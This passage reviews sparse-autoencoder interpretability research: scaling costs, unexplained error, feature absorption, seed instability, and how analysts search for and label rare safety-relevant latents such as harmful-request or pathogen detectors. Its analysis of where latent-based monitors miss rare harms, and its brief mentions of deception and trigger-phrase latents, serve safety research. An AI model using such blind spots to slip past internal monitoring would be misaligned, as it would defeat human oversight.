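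Most of these dead latents are probably true failures, because better training can usually prevent them. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Only 7 per cent of its latents were dead by the same test, compared with up to 90 per cent in runs without preventive measures.

This is good for efficiency, but it also implies that the dictionary has few latents for very rare concepts. About nine in ten latents that fire on one token in a hundred million would fail the test. Only 7 per cent of all latents failed, so at most about 8 per cent can be that rare or rarer.

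One of the measures to prevent dead latents might make rare concepts harder to learn. The researchers added a second term to the loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the rest of the dictionary has missed. A latent for a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would count as dead for nearly all of training, so between occurrences the extra term could train it to reconstruct errors on ordinary text instead. Neither team reports testing for this.

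Larger dictionaries also need more data. In the OpenAI experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as N^0.65 for GPT-4, more slowly than the number of latents N. The researchers note that this can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero. Templeton and colleagues reason that if learning a concept requires some fixed number of examples, the data has to grow in proportion to N.

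### The cost of a billion latents

Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that, if the relation between threshold and size holds at larger sizes, a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive latents to include a concept that occurs once per billion tokens. If the same share of latents were dead as in the 34M dictionary, it would need almost 3 billion in total.

A dictionary with a billion latents would be 62.5 times the size of OpenAI's. If the training data grew in proportion, it would reach 2.5 trillion tokens. The compute for training the autoencoder scales with the product of latents and tokens, so it would increase about 3,900-fold. If the data grew only as the number of latents to the power 0.65, compute would increase about 900-fold, but a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would then appear fewer than 600 times. These figures are for one layer of one model. Larger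 models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active latents.

A billion latents may not be enough either. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a dictionary that had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. The note says that, without a breakthrough in efficiency, features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* estimates that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take "billions or trillions of features".

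The coffee-shop argument assumes that each thing the model represents has its own feature. If the model instead combines more general features, as it might for New York City, the number of features could be much smaller.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the largest estimates. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, replied that a model's parameter count limits how many features it can represent. If so, finding them all would not necessarily take more compute than training the model did.

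The limit has to come from the parameters because the activations have plenty of room. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites a classical result that a constant times k log(m/k) neurons are enough to store *m* features if at most *k* are active in any input and the method for recovering them can be nonlinear. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can again grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Recovering features linearly is a stricter requirement, and the encoder of a sparse autoencoder is linear apart from its final step.

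Bushnaq's limit helps more if each feature uses many parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers could have up to 8 billion features if each needed only one parameter. A dictionary with a latent for each feature would then have about 65 trillion weights. If each feature needed 4,096 parameters, enough to specify one direction, the model could have only about 2 million features, and the dictionary would have about 16 billion weights, twice as many as the model. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Even in the second case, if a concept occurs ten times in the training data, there would be only ten examples of it to train the dictionary on.

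### What wider dictionaries still fail to rebuild

The curve that OpenAI researchers fitted to the reconstruction error for GPT-4 levels off at about 9 per cent of the variance, however much compute goes into training the autoencoder. If missing features were the only source of this error, it should keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grow. The error also weakens the model more than one might expect from this figure. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from the 16-million-latent dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

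In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined what this error consists of. They took existing dictionaries for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and for each one fitted the best linear formula for predicting the error from the original activation. The formula explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

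In the middle layers the researchers studied most closely, wider dictionaries with about the same number of active latents had less linear error. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant over dictionary sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare. Only the linear error shrinks as a dictionary learns more features, so the researchers infer that the missing features are mainly in the linear error.

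As a check, they trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These small differences fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer missing features, but they don't show that it contains none. Both kinds of error also worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so nonlinear error isn't harmless noise.

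This work suggests that a sparse autoencoder's unexplained error and the rare features it fails to learn are partly separate problems, although people have called both "dark matter". Widening the dictionary should reduce the number of missing rare features, but it may leave much of the unexplained error.

Average error is a poor measure of how well a dictionary represents any particular rare concept, since missing the concept completely would barely change it. Engels and colleagues measured error on about 247,000 activations, so a concept that occurs on one token in a million most likely did not appear among them. A developer who wants to know how well a dictionary represents pathogen research has to measure the error on text about pathogen research.

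Such a measurement could start with a small dictionary. Engels and colleagues found that large and small dictionaries have high reconstruction error on mostly the same tokens, and that a small dictionary's error on a token predicts a larger one's. If a small dictionary reconstructs the pathogen texts unusually badly, widening it will probably leave them among the worst reconstructed.

### Where the extra latents go

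Wider dictionaries use some of their additional latents to split concepts that smaller ones already represent, whereas the extrapolation to a billion latents assumes that they keep adding new concepts at the same rate. Templeton and colleagues found a San Francisco latent in the 1M dictionary that corresponds to two latents in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. Bussmann and Leask describe a similar division in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, where some latents in a larger dictionary carry information that the smaller one lacks, while others let it represent the same information with fewer active latents.

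This problem may be more serious when a common concept is curved. The activations for days of the week, for instance, lie roughly on a circle. Four latents can reconstruct any point on a circle, one for each side of its two dimensions. But when Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents. Each latent covered a shorter arc, and fewer had to be active at once.

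Each additional latent on the circle lowers the loss by only a little, but it does so on every token where the common concept occurs. To see how this can crowd out rare concepts, suppose a curved feature occurs on a tenth of tokens and its loss with n latents is n^−β, with β = 0.05. This is roughly the slope that Michaud and colleagues measured for points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. The *n*th latent then lowers the expected loss by about

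0.1 × 0.05 × n^−1.05

The first latent for an ordinary concept that occurs on one token in 10 million lowers the loss by at most 0.0000001. Adding another latent for the curved feature lowers the loss by more than that until the feature has about 30,000 latents.

In the model of Michaud and colleagues, if β is larger than α, which describes how fast feature frequencies fall, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, the share of latents that find new concepts shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. They simulated a case where the most common feature was curved and the rest were ordinary. With β much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

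The researchers don't claim that real dictionaries are in this state, and their experiments give good reason to think otherwise. The points in the examples above all had the same strength, but a feature in a real model can presumably be strong or weak. When the researchers let the strength vary, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Many latents crowded onto one curved feature should point in nearly identical directions, and very few of the latents they examined did.

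The value of α is even less certain. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire and found that frequency falls with rank at slopes of 0.57 and 0.74. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is 1 + α, which would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless case. Firing frequencies are also a poor guide to α, because a latent need not match one feature.

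In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including age, temperature, colour and days of the week. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use them. Sparse autoencoders spread each curve over many latents instead of representing it with a small, fixed group. Some of these latents responded to a narrow range of values, while others overlapped.

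This confirms that common curved concepts can take up more latents than they need. Bhalla and colleagues don't estimate what share of a large dictionary these concepts use, or whether rare concepts would otherwise get those latents. Representing each curve compactly might free some capacity, but no one has shown how much.

### The dictionaries that outside researchers can use

The 16-million- and 34-million-latent dictionaries belong to companies that trained them on their own closed models. Researchers elsewhere rely mostly on public sets, such as Llama Scope, Qwen-Scope, and Gemma Scope and its successor. One of the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues studied has about 262,000 latents.

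He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe another set of sparse autoencoders, for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The dictionaries they evaluate have 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the training data was about 9 billion tokens. The millions in the title are presumably a total over many dictionaries, since the researchers trained a separate one for each of three places in every layer. The larger total doesn't lower the threshold frequency, because the same common concepts can take up latents in every dictionary.

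If the relation from Claude 3 Sonnet holds at this much smaller size, a concept must occur on about one token in 65,000 to have an even chance of getting a latent in a dictionary of 65,000 latents. A concept that frequent would appear about 140,000 times in the training data, so the limit is the number of latents rather than a lack of examples. A concept that occurs on one token in 10 million would still appear about 900 times, but it would be about 150 times too rare for an even chance.

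The choice of text also affects which concepts are rare in training. He and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational content. Slurs and scam emails are probably rarer in it than on the open web, and virology is probably more common. A dictionary of the same size trained on unfiltered pages could therefore have latents for abuse that theirs lacks, even though both would describe the same model.

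## Why a learned latent may miss cases or vanish on retraining

A latent that seems to match a rare concept may still be of little use for monitoring it. The latent may fail to activate on some cases of the concept, and retraining the dictionary may not produce the same latent again.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A latent's specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires, and its sensitivity is the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. Machine-learning researchers usually call these precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative. If a latent fires on 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and on nothing else, its specificity is 100 per cent and its sensitivity is 10 per cent.

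An analyst who read all 100 firings in this example would find every one correct but never see the other 900 requests. Grading a latent's firings, as Templeton and colleagues did, therefore measures only specificity.

An analyst can trade false alarms for missed cases, or the reverse, by changing how strongly a latent must fire to count as an alarm. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" suits a latent in the Claude 3 Sonnet study only at very high activations, which it roughly estimates make up less than a tenth of the latent's firings. The text at a median firing is irrelevant to the bridge by the study's own grading. Ignoring weak firings would remove most of these false alarms but would also miss any real cases on which the latent fires weakly.

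### What tests of sensitivity have found

Researchers at Anthropic described an informal test of sensitivity in July 2024. For each of four concepts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of 160,000 passages of 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. The latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions mostly did not fire anywhere in the passages rated most relevant to them. For example, the brain-science latent did not fire in a passage on axon growth in the central nervous system that Claude had rated 10. The fourth concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare for the sample to yield enough relevant passages.

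Overly broad labels may be part of the problem. Other latents often fired where the labelled one did not, including one that tended to fire close to the word "brain". A latent for the history of tourist attractions fired in every passage on attractions rated 9 or higher. The researchers suggest that a group of latents may together represent a broad topic, although even this could not account for all clear cases.

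Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using labels. For each latent, they collected 15 texts on which it fired, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity, the share of the new texts on which it fired. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of about a million. Even among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one of the larger dictionaries, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the generated texts probably don't explain the misses, since human raters found 79 per cent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the latent's usual texts, compared with 83 per cent for real examples.

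These averages leave out rare latents. A latent had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens to be included. A second filter removed latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, the two filters excluded 79 per cent of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries.

The most direct comparison of rare and common latents comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and tested whether latents that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. As they increased the dictionary size and the number of active latents, *k*, together, this sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. When they varied the two separately, dictionary size made little difference, but raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity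 of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, even though it improved reconstruction.

Rare latents may drop out when a text is paraphrased because they often score just above the cut-off for the top *k*, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Among active latents nearest the cut-off, 94.1 per cent dropped out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it. Adding a training term that keeps latents near the cut-off ranked above their competitors raised the sensitivity of rare latents by almost 9 percentage points. Some of the dropouts may be correct, because a latent that tracks a particular wording should stop firing when the wording changes.

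The two studies disagree on the cause. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries and higher when more latents were active. The largest dictionary in the GPT-2 experiment had only 12,288 latents, so a width effect might appear only at larger sizes. More importantly, that experiment classed latents as rare if they fired on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activations. A concept that occurs on one token in a million is at least 5,000 times rarer, and neither study measured concepts nearly that rare.

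Researchers can measure sensitivity exactly on artificial data, where they know which features are present. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides activations built from 16,384 known features and scores each latent's precision and recall against its best-matching feature. About two-thirds of these features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature occurs only when a more general one does. These hierarchies cause one of the best-understood failures of sensitivity.

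### Splitting and absorption

Splitting a general latent into narrower ones, as happened with San Francisco, can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". An analyst can find both and combine them.

In absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues studied this with the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. They gave the small model Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word and recorded its activations on that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and found the Gemma Scope latent closest to the probe's direction. No dictionary's latents matched the probes' accuracy. In dictionaries with few latents active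 at once, the chosen latents tended to have high precision and low recall, and the reverse was true in dictionaries with many.

One latent looked like a good detector of words that start with "s". It fired on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. A different latent, specific to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did on other words.

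The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared if they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, so the "short" latent had absorbed the first-letter information.

To measure how often this happens, they collected words that the probe classified correctly but for which none of the letter's main latents activated. They set the other latents to zero and measured each one's effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and that latent's direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

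Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the main latent fires only weakly.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length one. The activation is **s** + **t** on the word "short" and **s** on other words that start with "s". Now let a number δ between 0 and 1 set the degree of absorption:

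| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | **s** − δ**t** | **s** | 1 − δ |
| Specific latent | **t** | **t** + δ**s** | 1 |

The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)**s** + **t** + δ**s**, which equals **s** + **t** for any δ. Other words that start with "s" are also unaffected, so absorption does not increase reconstruction error. But the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, which is lowest when δ = 1 and the general latent is inactive. If "short" makes up a share p of tokens, full absorption lowers the average penalty by λp.

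Absorption still lowers the penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet, but by less, because that penalty also counts the length of each decoder direction. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption instead frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

Absorption can occur even when the specific concept does not always imply the general one. In a toy experiment, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 per cent of the time, and the general latent still fired more weakly when both were present. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired weakly in some cases where both were present and not at all in others.

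### A gap in a "harmful request" latent

The same argument applies to a latent for harmful requests. Suppose one harmful request in a thousand asks how to make a virus more transmissible. If the dictionary also has a latent for these virus requests, training can lower the loss by silencing the general latent on them. The general latent could still fire on 99.9 per cent of harmful requests. A random test set of 500 harmful requests would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing none of the virus requests, and so of missing the gap.

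Absorption requires the rare kind of harm to have its own latent. In a smaller dictionary without one, the general latent might fire on the virus requests. Enlarging the dictionary could therefore make a monitor based on the general latent worse at catching these requests, even though the larger dictionary represents them better.

The specific latent still fires, so the information is preserved. A monitor that used both latents would catch the request, but its designer would have to know about the specific latent. Looking for latents whose directions overlap with the general latent's direction might help find it, although the overlap was small for "short".

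It is unclear how often absorption happens with real harmful requests. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deception as cases where it would matter, but they measured it only for spelling. The saving from absorption is proportional to p, so for a very rare kind of harm the training pressure towards it is weak, and training might end before it is complete. A later section covers tests of latents as classifiers of harmful prompts, but those tests measure the overall result and don't show how much of it absorption explains.

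### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to address such problems. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A general latent in a small group therefore can't rely on a specific latent outside it.

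In the example above, suppose the small group contains the general latent but not the one for "short", and its reconstruction error counts as much as the full dictionary's. The small group then reconstructs "short" as (1 − δ)**s**, with a squared error of 1 + δ². Full absorption (δ = 1) now doubles this error from 1 to 2. The sum of this error and the penalty λ(2 − δ) is lowest at δ = λ/2, so little absorption remains if λ is small.

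The drawback is that two latents are again active on "short" instead of one, so for the same number of active latents, the full dictionary can represent less of everything else. Training also requires computing a reconstruction for every group.

This protection may not extend to rare concepts. The small groups have few latents, and common concepts are likely to take them because they reduce the loss most. A general latent for pathogen modification and the latents for its still rarer variants might all be in the outermost group, where absorption still lowers the loss. Tian and colleagues also found that the average sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs falls as they get wider, as it did for the other types they tested.

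### Training again with a different seed

A sparse autoencoder's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

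By this definition, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, but longer training increased the overlap. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight.

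Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other dictionary was unrelated. A single training run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds.

Firing frequency only partly predicts whether a latent recurs across dictionaries. The latents that fired most often appeared in all nine dictionaries, and those that fired least often appeared in only one. Between these extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

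In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much higher than the figures above, possibly in part because the researchers compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same counterpart. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Those that reappeared in at most 5 per cent of the other runs fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for those that reappeared in at least 95 per cent.

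Removing the unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Many of the unstable latents responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. This suggests that most unstable latents are unimportant, but the test could miss one that matters for safety, because removing a latent for pathogen modification would also have almost no effect on an average over ordinary text.

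### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

The only comparison of dictionaries here for safety-relevant concepts is an informal one by a reader. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares 22 safety-relevant latents from the published catalogue for the 1M dictionary with those in the catalogue for the 34M dictionary. It found similar latents for seven, including the one for biological weapons, but not for the other 15, which included latents for phishing attacks and for the steps in building a nuclear weapon.

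The reader matched the latents by their short descriptions, and some matches are loose. For example, the reader paired "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with descriptions of people deceiving others. The catalogue also may not list every relevant latent in the 34M dictionary. One commenter was 80 per cent confident that searching the full dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the 15. The tally shows that the published examples differ, but it is weak evidence that the larger dictionary lacks these concepts.

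Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found much more agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in their 4,000-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,000 latents. They also prove that, if activations are built from a fixed set of features and training uses a suitable level of sparsity, larger dictionaries should recover more of those features, starting with the most common.

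Their theory also predicts that general latents lost as a dictionary grows will return if it grows further. They found examples of this in hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, where recovery at every level was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. These results conflict with the finding that absorption is more frequent in wider dictionaries. The models, the choice of sparsity or the range of dictionary sizes could explain the difference. Even if the theory is right, it predicts that common concepts will become stable first, so a rare general concept might return only in a dictionary much larger than anyone has trained.

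### Combining several dictionaries

If different runs find different concepts, an analyst can train several dictionaries and search all of them. Suppose a latent for some concept appears in 30 per cent of runs. Seven runs would have a 92 per cent chance of producing it at least once. If it appears in only 5 per cent, seven runs would have a 30 per cent chance, and reaching 90 per cent would take 45 runs.

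*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested two ways of combining dictionaries. The first averages the reconstructions of autoencoders that differ only in their seeds, which amounts to putting all of their latents into one dictionary. The second, called boosting, trains each new autoencoder on the part of the activation that the previous ones failed to reconstruct. The combined dictionaries reconstructed activations better, were more stable, and detected concepts better than a single dictionary with the same total number of latents.

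Neither method removes the bias toward common concepts. Training with different seeds mainly helps with concepts near the threshold frequency, because every run will probably miss a concept that is far below it. Boosting should find rarer concepts because earlier autoencoders have already accounted for many of the common ones, but each new autoencoder still minimizes an average over tokens.

Selecting latents for stability could make rare concepts even harder to find. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. But latents that seldom recur across runs also fire less often on average, so this procedure is likely to discard latents for rare concepts.

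### Random baselines and classical sparse coding

A latent with a clear meaning may not show that the model has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible automatic explanations of the latents. Some latents may therefore reflect patterns in the text that even an untrained network preserves. Korznikov and colleagues made further comparisons with random baselines in 2026, which Huang and colleagues cite as evidence that good reconstruction can make latents seem better than they are. An analyst who finds a promising latent for a rare danger should check whether the same procedure finds an equally promising one in a model with random weights.

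In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced part of the instability to the encoder, which computes all of a dictionary's activations in one fast but imprecise step. Classical sparse coding, an older method, instead searches for the best set of activations for each input. The researchers built a training method around such a search and compared it with six kinds of sparse autoencoder.

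On artificial data, the autoencoders recovered the true directions well when there were few features and their frequencies were similar. Recovery fell sharply with more features and more unequal frequencies. The new method recovered the directions nearly perfectly in all 16 settings. On real vision and language models, it improved agreement between seeds by 17.6 per cent for directions and 35.9 per cent for activations, relative to the average of the six autoencoders.

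The experiments also suggest that a latent may miss cases because the encoder fails to detect its direction reliably, even when the dictionary has learned that direction correctly. In one setting, a standard autoencoder had learned almost all of the directions correctly, yet its activations had a correlation of only 0.833 with the true ones. Searching for better activations while keeping the same directions raised this to 0.975. An analyst might therefore improve detection without retraining the dictionary, but the search takes more computation than a single encoder step, which matters if a monitor has to run on every token.

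In the most unequal setting, the rarest artificial feature would have occurred in very roughly one activation in 2,000, which is not rare by the standards of safety work. We can't tell from the nearly perfect recovery there whether the method can learn a feature that occurs on one token in a million.

### Different but valid divisions

Runs can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, one dictionary might divide text about weapons by type of weapon, and another by whether the text describes making or using them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

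Gerasimov and colleagues give the best evidence for this view. The unstable latents in their experiment seldom recurred individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of the space in every run. In an artificial model, autoencoders recovered the space spanned by a set of true features without recovering the features themselves. However, the effective dimension of the part shared across runs, a measure of how many directions the latents use, was about 60 per cent of the full number of dimensions. Agreement between two dictionaries on a region this large is weak evidence that both can distinguish pathogen modification from vaccine research.

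How much this matters depends on what the dictionary is for. If an analyst wants a monitor, instability between seeds is tolerable, because one good latent is enough and it doesn't change once the dictionary is trained. The analyst still has to measure the latent's sensitivity on independently collected examples, including the rare kinds of harm, and repeat the test whenever a new version of the model requires a new dictionary. If the analyst wants to show that a model has no feature for some danger, failing to find a latent in one dictionary is very weak evidence, since the next seed might produce one.

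## Finding and naming the right latent among millions

A dictionary can contain a good latent for a rare concept without anyone knowing which latent it is. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million alive latents, and an analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need almost four years without a break. Analysts therefore start with a concept, look for latents that respond to it, guess each candidate's meaning from the texts that activate it, and sometimes check the guess by forcing the latent on. Most of these steps are harder when the concept is rare.

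### Searching with prompts

Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for latents by giving the model a prompt about a concept and looking at which ones fired most strongly. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest latent was the one for the bridge itself. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

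The most active latents often respond to punctuation, syntax or other irrelevant details of the prompt. In those cases, the researchers used several prompts and kept only the latents that fired on all of them. They often added negative prompts, which lack the concept, and discarded any latent that fired on those. Sometimes they had Claude write the prompts, such as a varied set about AIs pretending to be good. To find a latent for unsafe code, they fitted a linear classifier to all the latents' activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, and looked for latents that separated the two.

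An analyst who already has one relevant latent can also look at others with similar directions. Near a latent for immunology, the team found groups of latents for particular diseases, vaccines and weakened immune systems. This could help with finding rare concepts, since the analyst can start from a related concept that is common.

Strong activation is a poor guide to which latents affect the model's answer, so the researchers also ranked latents by attribution. This estimates how much a latent contributes to the model's preference for one next token over another:

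attributionᵢ = fᵢ (g · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the latent's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which describes how the preference would change if the activation vector moved slightly in any direction. In a test of attribution, the model had to complete a prompt with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The Los Angeles Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation on this prompt, and the California latent ranked 97th. Both were among the five latents whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", and attribution ranked the same five highest.

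Attribution also led the team to a general latent for harm. When a user asked how to synthesize methamphetamine, this latent contributed most to the model predicting "cannot" after "I". The method needs a prompt where the concept changes the output, so it can't find the latent for a trigger phrase that the analyst doesn't know.

### Matches by chance and by resemblance

Filtering with only a few prompts can leave latents that match by coincidence. Suppose an analyst has three prompts about modifying a pathogen, and each of the 12 million alive latents fires on a random 1 per cent of prompts. The expected number that fire on all three by chance is

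12,000,000 × 0.01³ = 12

so the right latent, if there is one, would be among about a dozen wrong ones. Three negative prompts would barely help, because a latent that fires on 1 per cent of prompts stays silent on all three about 97 per cent of the time. Two more positive prompts would cut the expected number to about 0.001, but for a rare concept two more may be hard to get.

The 1 per cent figure is realistic only for long prompts. It means that 120,000 latents fire somewhere in each prompt, which would take at least 400 tokens because fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token. A 20-token prompt can activate at most about 6,000 latents, or 0.05 per cent of the total, and three such prompts would almost never share a latent by chance.

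Real latents don't fire at random, though, and I suspect similarity between the prompts is the bigger problem. If 2,000 latents respond to things like punctuation and each fires on half of all prompts, about 250 of them will fire on all three. Three negative prompts would help here, leaving about 31.

Examples of a rare concept may also have much else in common. Three texts about the same laboratory technique probably have similar vocabulary, units and sentence structure, and the latents for all of these will pass the filter. Removing these latents requires negative prompts that match the positive ones in everything except the concept, such as a harmless protocol in the same format. Whoever writes these prompts must know the field well enough to tell a harmless protocol from a dangerous one.

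### Labels from the strongest examples

Once a search has produced candidate latents, the analyst needs labels for them. According to *SAGE* (2025), the standard approach has been to have a language model write each label from the examples that activate the latent most strongly, ever since Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons in 2023. Templeton and colleagues found that labels made every search method much more effective, because an analyst could quickly see what each latent might represent.

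The example texts for Claude 3 Sonnet's latents came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research datasets. They included none of the chat-format dialogues on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model, so the researchers warn that the examples may not show what latents specific to that format respond to.

A latent for a rare concept can get too broad a label if the sample used to label it doesn't contain that concept. Suppose a latent responds strongly to instructions for making a virus more transmissible and weakly to other virology. If the sample contains no such instructions, the latent's strongest examples will be ordinary virology papers, and the label will be "virology". That label would describe every example correctly, but an analyst searching the labels for dangerous content would miss the latent. A latent for a planted trigger phrase might have no examples in the sample.

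Labels for common subjects can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, labels as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The latent responded to Dart, a programming language, and texts written from this narrower description activated it strongly. Testing labels on newly written texts is useful for rare concepts because it doesn't require finding natural examples. For dangerous concepts, however, someone would have to write realistic dangerous text.

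Searching by label alone can give very different results from other methods. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a language model read the labels of latents from a public set of dictionaries and picked out those related to safety. Of these, 8,718 fired on a pool of safety-related training examples. The paper's usual scoring method selected 54,390 latents for the same pool. These included 7,509 of the 8,718 chosen by label, which made up less than 14 per cent of the larger set. The scoring method may be too inclusive, or the labels may omit what makes many of the latents relevant, and the overlap alone doesn't show which.

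### The 2024 catalogue of safety-relevant latents

Templeton and colleagues used these search methods to catalogue possibly safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their appendix lists 90 latents, with 22 from the 1M dictionary and 68 from the 34M one. The catalogue includes latents for racist and sexist language, misinformation, deception, power-seeking, software vulnerabilities, crime, weapons of mass destruction and the dangers of AI.

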